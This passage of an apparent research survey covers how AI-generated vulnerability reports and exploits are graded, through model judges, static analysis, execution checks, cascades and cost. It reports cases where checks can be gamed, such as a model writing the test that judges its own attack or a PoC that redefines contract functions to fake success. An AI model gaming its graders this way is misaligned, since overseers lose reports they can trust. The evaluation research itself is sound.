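*Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) compared eight models with human labels on 240 reports from Huntr, which pays people for finding flaws. The vendor and the reporter had agreed on the CVSS metrics for each report. The best combination of model and prompt gave 49.6% of the reports the right severity level. Answering "medium" every time would have been right for 39%. Further training raised one small model to 56%, but the researchers had chosen the training settings using the same test reports.

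The errors were mostly in one direction. Every combination of model and prompt rated at least 45% of the reports too high. When the prompt included an example, no model recognized more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws. Feng and colleagues trace the errors to three misreadings:

- The model treats harm that could happen as harm that the report has shown.
- It treats extensive damage as if the attack had also crossed into another system's area of authority.
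- It treats missing information as the worst case.

The first misreading matters most for offensive output, because reporters often claim more than their evidence supports. Rewards on such platforms also typically rise with severity, which gives reporters a reason to describe the worst outcome. Feng and colleagues add that one plausible attack is enough to justify a high rating, whereas justifying a low one means showing that nothing worse is possible, and reports rarely include evidence of that.

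Most of these models are old, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the accuracy figures may be weak evidence of how well current judges perform. The researchers also tried a newer model on four reports. One showed that a user could change an account's e-mail address without entering a password. The model inferred that an attacker could take over the account, which the reporter had not claimed, and gave a score of 6.1. When the researchers separated the claims from the observed effect, the score fell to 4.2. But in three of the four cases, two published human ratings differed, so the correct score is unclear.

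Some errors are easy to prevent. Two models chose metrics that give a score of 10.0 but reported 9.8. A grader can prevent this by having the model choose the metrics and an ordinary program calculate the score.

### What an attack is worth to an attacker

A correct severity rating still leaves operational value open. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, approach it through the attacker's costs. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, argue that the main danger is a model that makes expensive parts of an attack cheap. They divide an attack into seven stages, from studying the target to achieving the final goal, and propose four steps:

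1. Choose typical attacks from records of real incidents and of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.
2. Find the bottlenecks, the stages that cost attackers the most time, effort or skill.
3. Test how much a model helps with those stages.
4. Combine the results into an estimate of how much cheaper the attack becomes.

A flag can show that a model completed a stage, but the last step also requires knowing what that stage would have cost without the model. Rodriguez and colleagues used incident data and asked experts for estimates, and they acknowledge that the costs are subjective and depend on context.

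Operational value has several parts, and a grader can measure something about each.

| Part of the value | What a grader can measure | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | How often the exploit works in repeated runs | How often it works on machines the attacker knows little about |
| Stealth | Which alerts it sets off in chosen detection tools | Whether a particular victim would notice |
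| Cost | Model fees, running time and human help | What the attack would have cost otherwise |
| Novelty | Whether published attacks use the same method | Whether attackers already use it in secret |
| Reach | How many systems run the vulnerable version | How many have the settings the attack needs |
| Help to a less skilled attacker | How people perform with and without the model | Whether those people resemble real attackers |

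The cost of a run is easy to record but can be misleading. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5's successful runs cost about $23 each, but someone who doesn't know in advance which runs will succeed has to pay for the failures too. At an average of $34.55 for each of the 898 tasks, the 120 successes cost about $259 each. That figure still excludes the work of finding the flaw, because the benchmark supplies it. Costs also vary with the software around the model. On ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley report an average of $51 per run for GPT-5.5 with their own program and $10 with Codex, which reached similar capabilities.

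Reliability can mean how often a model produces an exploit or how often that exploit works. Mythos Preview used 18 flaws to run its own code, and for the median flaw it succeeded in two of three runs. That measures the first kind of reliability. The second matters once an attacker has the exploit, because they can reuse it without the model.

Whether an attack counts as novel depends heavily on who judges it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) defines a novel attack partly as one that "a skilled human attacker would recognize as effective". Two specialists had dismissed the V8 exploit as too complex before Mythos Preview carried it out, so it would have failed this test as a written plan. Under this definition, a model judge whose grades match the experts' may mark down the most original attacks.

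Researchers call a model's help to an attacker uplift. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines one form of it as a ratio:

efficacy uplift = probability of success with AI / probability of success without AI

Uplift is a ratio, so an attacker whose chance of success rises from 1% to 2% has the same uplift as one whose chance rises from 40% to 80%, although the second change is likely to matter far more to victims. To estimate this ratio, a grader needs results from people working without the model, which a benchmark that tests only models can't provide. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) nevertheless calls a capture-the-flag benchmark "a meaningful proxy for cyber-offensive uplift". Such a benchmark shows what the model can do by itself, but a beginner might be unable to direct the model, and an expert might gain little from using it.

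Someone also has to decide how much uplift is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes a company policy that sets its limit at "material uplift" without defining how much that is. Real incidents don't show where to set the limit either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that attack reports are rarely enough to tell with confidence whether AI or something else caused a trend.

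### Attack plans and malicious programs

An attack plan has no effect until someone carries it out, so a model judge must grade it from the text and any information it has about the target. The judge can check whether the named software exists in the described network and whether each step provides what the next one needs, but it can't observe whether the steps work. If it assesses each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will assess every step of a ten-step plan correctly only about 60% of the time.

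According to Rodriguez and colleagues, CyberSecEval has a second model grade free-text answers to security questions. A good answer shows knowledge useful to an attacker, but many plans fail on details the text leaves out. A grader can test a plan by having a person or an agent follow it in a cyber range. If the attack succeeds, at least one version of the plan works there, but if it fails, either the plan or the way it was carried out may be at fault.

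A model judge has less to decide about malicious programs, because a grader can run one on an isolated machine and check whether it encrypts the test files or sends planted data to a listening server. The judge must still decide whether the program would be useful against a real victim. A program that encrypts files may be easy to write, and attackers may already have better ones.

Tests of malware and evasion also tend to use flags. Rodriguez and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, 50 unpublished challenges and counted a success when the flag appeared in the model's commands, their output or its answer. The model solved 11, with success rates of 40% for avoiding detection, 30% for developing malware and 6% for exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers conclude that the model could be moderately effective at helping attackers stay undetected. The flags support that conclusion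 only to the extent that the detection in the challenges resembles what defenders use.

*StealthBench* (2026) has model judges read the complete record of an attack and grade how stealthy it was. The record may show that an agent scanned a whole network when it needed only one machine, which checking only for a captured flag would miss. But whether anyone would have noticed depends on the victim's monitoring. The judges' grades would be easier to trust if someone had compared them with real alarms, such as those in Liang and colleagues' firewall test.

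### The dispute over model judges

Lee and Brumley built ExploitBench partly to avoid model judges, and they give three reasons. First, a verdict depends on which model is the judge and reflects that model's biases. Second, a judge may not distinguish between an attacker who claims to be able to write anywhere in memory and one who has shown it, which is a critical difference in security. Third, a judge may grade the same work differently on different occasions, even with settings meant to prevent this. If a model is trained on those grades, the variation makes it harder for the model to learn what led to success.

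The second objection is strongest when a judge decides whether an attack worked, as in a study of Linux kernel flaws that Lee and Brumley cite. The objection is weaker against ExploitGym, where the attack must capture a secret flag before the judge sees it. A persuasive but false claim of success therefore never reaches the judge, which decides only which flaw the attack used.

Consistency also doesn't make a grader right. SEC-bench Pro's fixed rule made far more errors than the judge did, and it would presumably repeat most of its wrong rejections if run again. Lee and Brumley's checks are far stricter than that rule but, like a captured flag, they don't identify the flaw behind an attack.

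Some questions have no fixed test, including questions about stealth and real-world reliability, which ExploitBench does not grade. Repeated runs against chosen targets could partly answer these questions, but someone would still have to choose the targets and decide how much each result matters. If model judges are excluded, people have to make those decisions.

The first objection, bias, applies to every judge, and its direction can't be assumed. In ExploitGym, the Claude judge made two errors, both too generous. In SEC-bench Pro, the judge was too strict in 13 of its 17 errors. The models that rated CVSS severity mostly rated flaws as more severe than they were. A grader therefore has to measure a judge's errors separately for each kind of question.

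### Does skill at attribution carry over to value?

The results for attribution are much better than those for severity, but they come from different models, so the question may not explain the whole gap. Newer models may have narrowed it. According to Anthropic's figures, as relayed by the technology company WaveSpeed, experts manually checked 198 Mythos Preview reports, and their severity ratings were within one level of the model's for 98% of them. The model wrote these reports itself, and most of them probably described serious flaws, so the figures don't show whether it would also recognize minor ones.

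Severity is also easier to judge than operational value, because it has published definitions and many existing ratings. For stealth or usefulness to a criminal, there are few correct answers to compare a model's judgments with. There aren't enough experts even to check whether every reported flaw is real, which is a simpler question. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities by May 2026. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 and confirmed 1,726, or 91%, though a confirmed flaw may still be worthless to an attacker. Nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119.

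Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) had several families of models rate more than 31,000 published vulnerabilities. The models tended to get the same ones wrong, and combining their answers improved the results only slightly. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) argues that raters who all see the same distorted evidence can agree perfectly and still be wrong. He also found that 26 of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents gave no measure of agreement that corrected for chance, although he chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, so they may not be typical.

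The judge may also have less knowledge than the attacking model. In attribution, it can partly compensate by tracing the exploit through the code. When it assesses a plan's value, it has to predict what an attacker could achieve, and a weaker judge may reject a method it can't analyze. Using the attacking model as its own judge removes this gap, but the judge would probably make the same mistakes as the attacker.

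Researchers could test a model judge by having it predict which flaws in a collection are exploitable, then checking those predictions as stronger models attack the same flaws. ExploitGym's pooled results show that confirmed answers accumulate this way, though only for flaws that turn out to be exploitable. Judgments about stealth and criminal value would take even longer to check, since attackers who go unnoticed leave few public records.

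## How are the three graders combined for different kinds of output?

Model judges do best when they can see the results of a run, and an analyzer's alarms are more useful once they have been tested. Many systems therefore combine graders, and the best combination depends on what the attacking model has produced. The table assumes that the grader can build and run the target.

| Output | Strongest available check | What static analysis adds | What is left to a judge |
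|---|---|---|---|
| Reported flaw | A PoC whose effect disappears on the repaired program, or with harmless input if no repair exists | Whether a route leads from outside input to the named line | Whether the effect matches the report's explanation |
| Memory-safety PoC | A sanitizer crash on the vulnerable build but not on the patched one | The likely route to the faulty code | Whether the crash comes from the assigned flaw |
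| Web exploit | A planted secret or changed record that the agent could not reach any other way | Possible injection routes | Which flaw the attack used |
| Kernel or browser exploit | Random challenges or a fresh flag on a release build with protections on | Little beyond locating suspicious code | Which flaw the attack used, and its value against real systems |
| Smart-contract attack | Balances or ownership before and after the attack, on a private copy of the blockchain | Suspicious functions and the functions that call them | Whether the change breaks the contract's intended rules |
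| Access-control or logic flaw | An attempt by a user without permission, followed by a check of the data | Missing checks, if a rule specifies where they belong | Who should have permission |
| Malicious program | A run on an isolated machine with planted files and a listening server | Harmful code that the run did not reach | Usefulness against a real victim |
| Multi-step intrusion | A flag at the final goal of a defended cyber range, with a record of all activity | Little, except for programs used along the way | Stealth, and success on other networks |
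| Written plan | A person or agent carrying it out in a cyber range | Nothing, unless the plan contains code | Every step that nobody carries out |

For the invented function `delete_invoice`, a grader could send a request without logging in and see whether the invoice disappears. If it does, someone still has to decide whether that should be allowed. The answer is obvious for invoices but may not be for a shared document.

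### A cascade that ends in a run

In a cascade, each grader examines only what the previous one passed. Designers usually put the cheap graders first so that the expensive ones have less to do. Korda and Evron (2026), in *OpenAnt*, describe an open-source system with six stages:

1. A parser extracts every function from a project and records which functions call which.
2. A fixed filter keeps the functions that outside input can reach, such as those that handle web requests.
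3. Claude Sonnet 4 explores the code around each remaining function and keeps those it considers exposed to attack.
4. Claude Opus 4 looks for a flaw in each of these.
5. Opus 4 then tries to work out an attack as an outsider with only a browser and no administrator rights. It has to consider several approaches, and the attack must harm someone other than the attacker.
6. Sonnet 4 writes a test that carries out the attack in an isolated container and outputs a verdict.

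Korda and Evron ran OpenAnt on eight projects, including OpenSSL and WordPress. Of 64,132 functions, 2,281 passed the fixed filter and 586 passed the exposure check. Opus 4 flagged 376 of them and still considered 190 exploitable after trying to work out attacks. The final tests reproduced 144.

The largest group of findings involved missing authorization, a flaw that rule-based analyzers often overlook. OpenAnt's tests reproduced 21 of these 29 findings. They also reproduced 16 of 18 findings that an attacker could reach files outside the permitted folder, but only 2 of 6 findings that an attacker could exhaust the system's resources.

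The 76% reproduction rate is weaker evidence for the attack reasoning in stage 5 than the independent validation Korda and Evron consider it to be, because the same model writes both the attack and the test used to judge whether it succeeded. Such a test can pass when the attack works only against an imitation of the flaw, as Gezgin and colleagues found with other PoCs. Korda and Evron don't report checking the attacks against patched versions or manually reviewing the 144 successes.

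The results also don't show how many real flaws the early stages discarded. Evron (2026), in *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, acknowledges that fixed filtering steps can discard real flaws without anyone noticing, and that published evaluations, including OpenAnt's, don't measure how often this happens.

### Static analysis with rules written by a model

OpenAnt's fixed filter depends on its designers' rules for where outside input enters a program. *QRS* (Tsigkourakos and Patsakis, 2026) instead has a model write new CodeQL queries for each Python package. The model suggests a possible flaw, then writes a query to look for it. If the query fails, the model has three attempts to repair it before it must change approach or drop the idea.

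A second agent reads the code around each match and decides whether the flaw is real. If it is confident, it must also write a short PoC. A third agent reviews the evidence without seeing the earlier discussion, so that it is less likely to repeat the others' mistakes. None of the agents can run the PoC, so the automated part of QRS ends with a model's judgement. Human experts then accept or reject each finding.

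The paper's summary gives QRS a "detection accuracy" of 90.6% on 20 known vulnerabilities. This is the share of final verdicts that agreed with the experts (29 of 32) when QRS used one DeepSeek model. That version found only 15 of the 20 vulnerabilities, but its published recall is 100% because the calculation counts a real flaw as missed only if the last agent rejected it. The calculation therefore leaves out the five vulnerabilities that this version never found. Versions with other models found four of those five.

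Tsigkourakos and Patsakis also scanned the 100 most downloaded Python packages with ten combinations of models and settings. Precision ranged from 22% to 49%, so the experts rejected more than half of the findings the agents had accepted. Together, the scans found 39 vulnerabilities, of which 29 were already public. Five others received new CVE numbers, and their PoCs all worked. Maintainers acknowledged the remaining five but did not treat them as new vulnerabilities.

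### Letting the run decide

In an execution-grounded design, a model may write the runtime check, but the verdict depends on what happens when the check runs. *SmartPoC* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) applies this design to reports about smart contracts. One example is a contract that records who owns each digital collectible and lets anyone claim any of them. An attacker who claims one makes no immediate profit, so a grader that checks only for stolen money would miss the flaw.

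SmartPoC checks such a report in five steps:

1. It selects the functions named in the report and others that the attack may need. An attacker may have to deposit money, for instance, before exploiting a flaw in withdrawals.
2. A model writes a PoC, and a fixed program removes any code that redefines the contract's own functions. Otherwise the model could insert a flaw and then attack it.
3. SmartPoC runs the PoC and returns any errors to the model, which has a limited number of attempts to fix them.
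4. The model chooses a value that the attack should change, such as the owner of a collectible, and adds code to record it before and after the attack.
5. SmartPoC runs the PoC again. If the value has changed, a model decides whether the change supports the report.

Chen and colleagues also tested SmartPoC on 239 cases in which they had repaired the flaw but left the report unchanged. In 121 of them, the model still produced a PoC that ran without errors. The comparison in the last two steps rejected 119 of these.

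Experts agreed with 117 of SmartPoC's 119 confirmations on one collection of vulnerable contracts and 365 of 370 on another, for precision of about 98% and 99%. But nearly all the reports in those collections described real flaws, so SmartPoC had few false reports it could wrongly confirm. When it checked alarms from six analyzers, precision fell to between 75% and 80% in the samples that experts reviewed. Vague alarms caused some of the false confirmations. The analyzer with the shortest descriptions accounted for 20 of them, and in 14 of those the model had misinterpreted the alarm.

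In SmartPoC, a model chooses which value to watch and decides whether the change matters. Chen and colleagues say that SmartPoC does not use a model as a judge, because the verdict rests on evidence from the run, but this is only partly true. The run does limit the model, which can't confirm a flaw if nothing changes. The researchers acknowledge that a PoC may pass by altering the contract's behaviour or bypassing the intended route, and that their fixed program can't catch every case.

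### One cascade in numbers

All the rates in this example are invented. Suppose a model reports 1,000 flaws, of which 100 are real. Static analysis passes 50% of the real flaws and 20% of the false ones. Execution then confirms 80% of the real flaws it receives and 5% of the false ones. A judge accepts 95% of the real flaws that remain and a third of the false ones. The table compares this strict first filter with a loose one that passes 90% of the real flaws and 60% of the false ones.

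| Reports remaining | Strict filter: real | Strict filter: not real | Loose filter: real | Loose filter: not real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 900 | 100 | 900 |
| After static analysis | 50 | 180 | 90 | 540 |
| After execution | 40 | 9 | 72 | 27 |
| After the judge | 38 | 3 | 68 | 9 |

The recall of the whole cascade is the product of the stages' recalls:

- strict filter: 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 38%
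- loose filter: 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 68%

The strict cascade accepts 41 reports, of which 38 are real, a precision of 93%. Its final list does not show the 62 real flaws it lost. The first stage discards 50 of these, and even perfect execution and a perfect judge could not recover them, because they never reach those stages. The loose filter finds 30 more real flaws at a slightly lower precision of 88%, but it requires 630 runs instead of 230, or about 13 extra runs for each extra flaw.

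The grader can estimate the loss by testing a random sample of the rejected reports. The strict filter rejects 770 reports, including the 50 real ones, so a sample of 100 should contain six or seven real flaws. Execution will miss some of those too, so the estimate is likely to be low unless experts also examine the sample.

Grouping reports can also cause real flaws to be missed. In *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a scanner attacked two web applications built for security training, and a model reviewed the results. The scanner combined 91 detections into about 30 alerts. When the model gave one verdict per alert, rejecting a false detection also rejected any real ones in the same alert.

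Sun and colleagues therefore sent each request again and had the model judge each response separately. When they told the model where to look for evidence, the share of real flaws that survived both stages rose from 52% to 62%, and the share of false alarms removed rose from 43% to 48%. The published figures imply that the second increase came from removing one more false alarm, 10 of 21 instead of 9.

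### When graders make the same mistakes

The invented calculation assumes that the graders' errors are independent, so a false report that passes one stage is no more likely than any other to pass the next. In practice, whatever leads one grader to accept a false report may also lead the others to accept it.

Execution wrongly confirms 5% of unreal flaws, or 45 if it tested all 900. If the graders' errors are independent, the strict filter removes 36 of those 45 and the judge removes six of the remaining nine, leaving three. Suppose instead that all 45 pass static analysis because they describe plausible routes through the code, and that the judge accepts them all because each comes with an apparently successful run. Each grader's error rate over the full 900 can stay the same, but the final list now contains 45 false reports alongside the 38 real ones, and precision falls from 93% to 46%.

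Shared errors can also make a strict filter less harmful than it seems. In the example, execution fails on 20 of the 100 real flaws. If static analysis already rejected all 20, execution would confirm all 50 remaining flaws instead of 40. Loosening the filter could then add at most 30 confirmed flaws.

Errors by model agents can be closely linked. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, some instructed to challenge the finding, unanimously accepted a flaw in OpenSSL that a single test run showed did not exist. If each agent had independently had a 50% chance of being fooled, all of them would have been wrong about once in 10²⁴ cases.

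Judges probably share errors partly because they all read the same report. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* warns that the report under review may bias a judge, and that invented details are hard to recognize without checking them against the code. Designers should therefore measure each grader's errors on the reports that reach it, because those reports have already passed the earlier graders.

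### What a verified finding costs

Cascades exist mainly because checking a possible flaw takes far longer than proposing one. In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, Zhang and colleagues analyzed 300 vulnerability searches by the model Qwen3.8-Flash. Checking a possible flaw took 11.1 times as long as proposing it, and checks used 73.8% of the running time. The model proposed 9,551 possible flaws, began checking 7,301 of them and abandoned 4,576 of those checks, so it reached a conclusion on only 29% of the flaws it proposed.

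These figures describe an agent searching for flaws, so a grader that receives finished reports may spend its time differently. They also come from a single model, which labelled the steps itself. Zhang and colleagues counted unclear steps as checking, which makes 73.8% an upper limit.

Published costs per finding vary widely, partly because "verified" means something different in each system.

| System | Published cost | Cost per finding |
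|---|---|---|
| OpenAnt | $1,461 for eight projects | About $10 for each of the 144 findings its tests reproduced |
| QRS | $543 for 1,000 scans | About $14 for each of the 39 vulnerabilities, or $54 for each of the 10 that were not already public |
| SmartPoC | $0.03 for each report tested | About $0.09 for each real flaw, if the precision in the expert sample holds for all its confirmations |

SmartPoC is cheapest partly because other tools had already found the suspected flaws. Costs also vary widely between targets, which the averages don't show. OpenAnt spent $443 on OpenSSL and reproduced one finding, but spent only $6 on a small web shop and reproduced three. The exposure check accounted for 73% of OpenAnt's total cost. Korda and Evron estimate that analyzing every function would have cost about $23,700, so the fixed filter avoided most of that cost, but it is unknown how many flaws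 it missed.

None of these figures includes the time people spend reviewing the findings. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) proposes counting it, along with the time maintainers spend on the reports they receive. In the invented cascade, suppose an expert needs two hours at $100 an hour to check each report. Reviewing the strict cascade's 41 accepted reports costs $8,200, or about $216 for each real flaw. Reviewing all 1,000 would cost $200,000, or $2,000 for each real flaw. Both per-flaw costs are far higher than the $10 in model fees that OpenAnt needed for each reproduced finding.

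Human review corrects some of the model's mistakes but slows the process. In an update on Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws in widely used software, Anthropic reports that reviewers checked 1,752 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, and confirmed that 1,094 (62%) were high or critical. Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step". According to the security company VulnCheck, only 9.8% of the project's findings had reached a maintainer after five months.

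Running every possible attack also takes a lot of resources, so Pourleyli and colleagues recommend running only selected ones. Anyone reporting the grades then has to tell readers which attacks were run.

### What an evaluation should report

Evaluators of offensive output should first state which check produced each verdict. "Verified" could mean that a sanitizer reported an error, that a secret matched, or that a script written by the attacking model printed a success message. If they use a cascade, they should also give the number of reports that entered and left each stage, and the results of any checks on rejected reports.

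The test environment matters just as much. Korda and Evron state that OpenAnt's test containers had 512 megabytes of memory, a read-only file system and a two-minute limit. An attack that needs more time or several connected services might fail there but work elsewhere. For exploits, the evaluation should also list the software versions, the protections that were on and the attacker's initial access.

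Untested cases should have their own category. OpenAnt's results, for example, divide the 46 findings that the tests did not confirm by outcome. The result was inconclusive in 24 cases, the test itself failed in 8, the test ran without reproducing the flaw in 13, and a defence blocked the attack in one. Counting all 46 as false alarms would be wrong, since at least 32 never got a clear test. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* also lists the conditions that remain unresolved when it can't run an attack.

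Finally, the evaluation should report the share of verdicts that rest on judgement. For OpenAnt's 190 findings, that share is at least 24%, because only the model's reasoning supports the 46 unconfirmed ones. In the invented strict cascade, static analysis rejects 770 reports, failed runs reject another 181, and the judge decides the remaining 49. Calling all 1,000 verdicts "execution-verified" would be wrong for the 770 reports that were never run.
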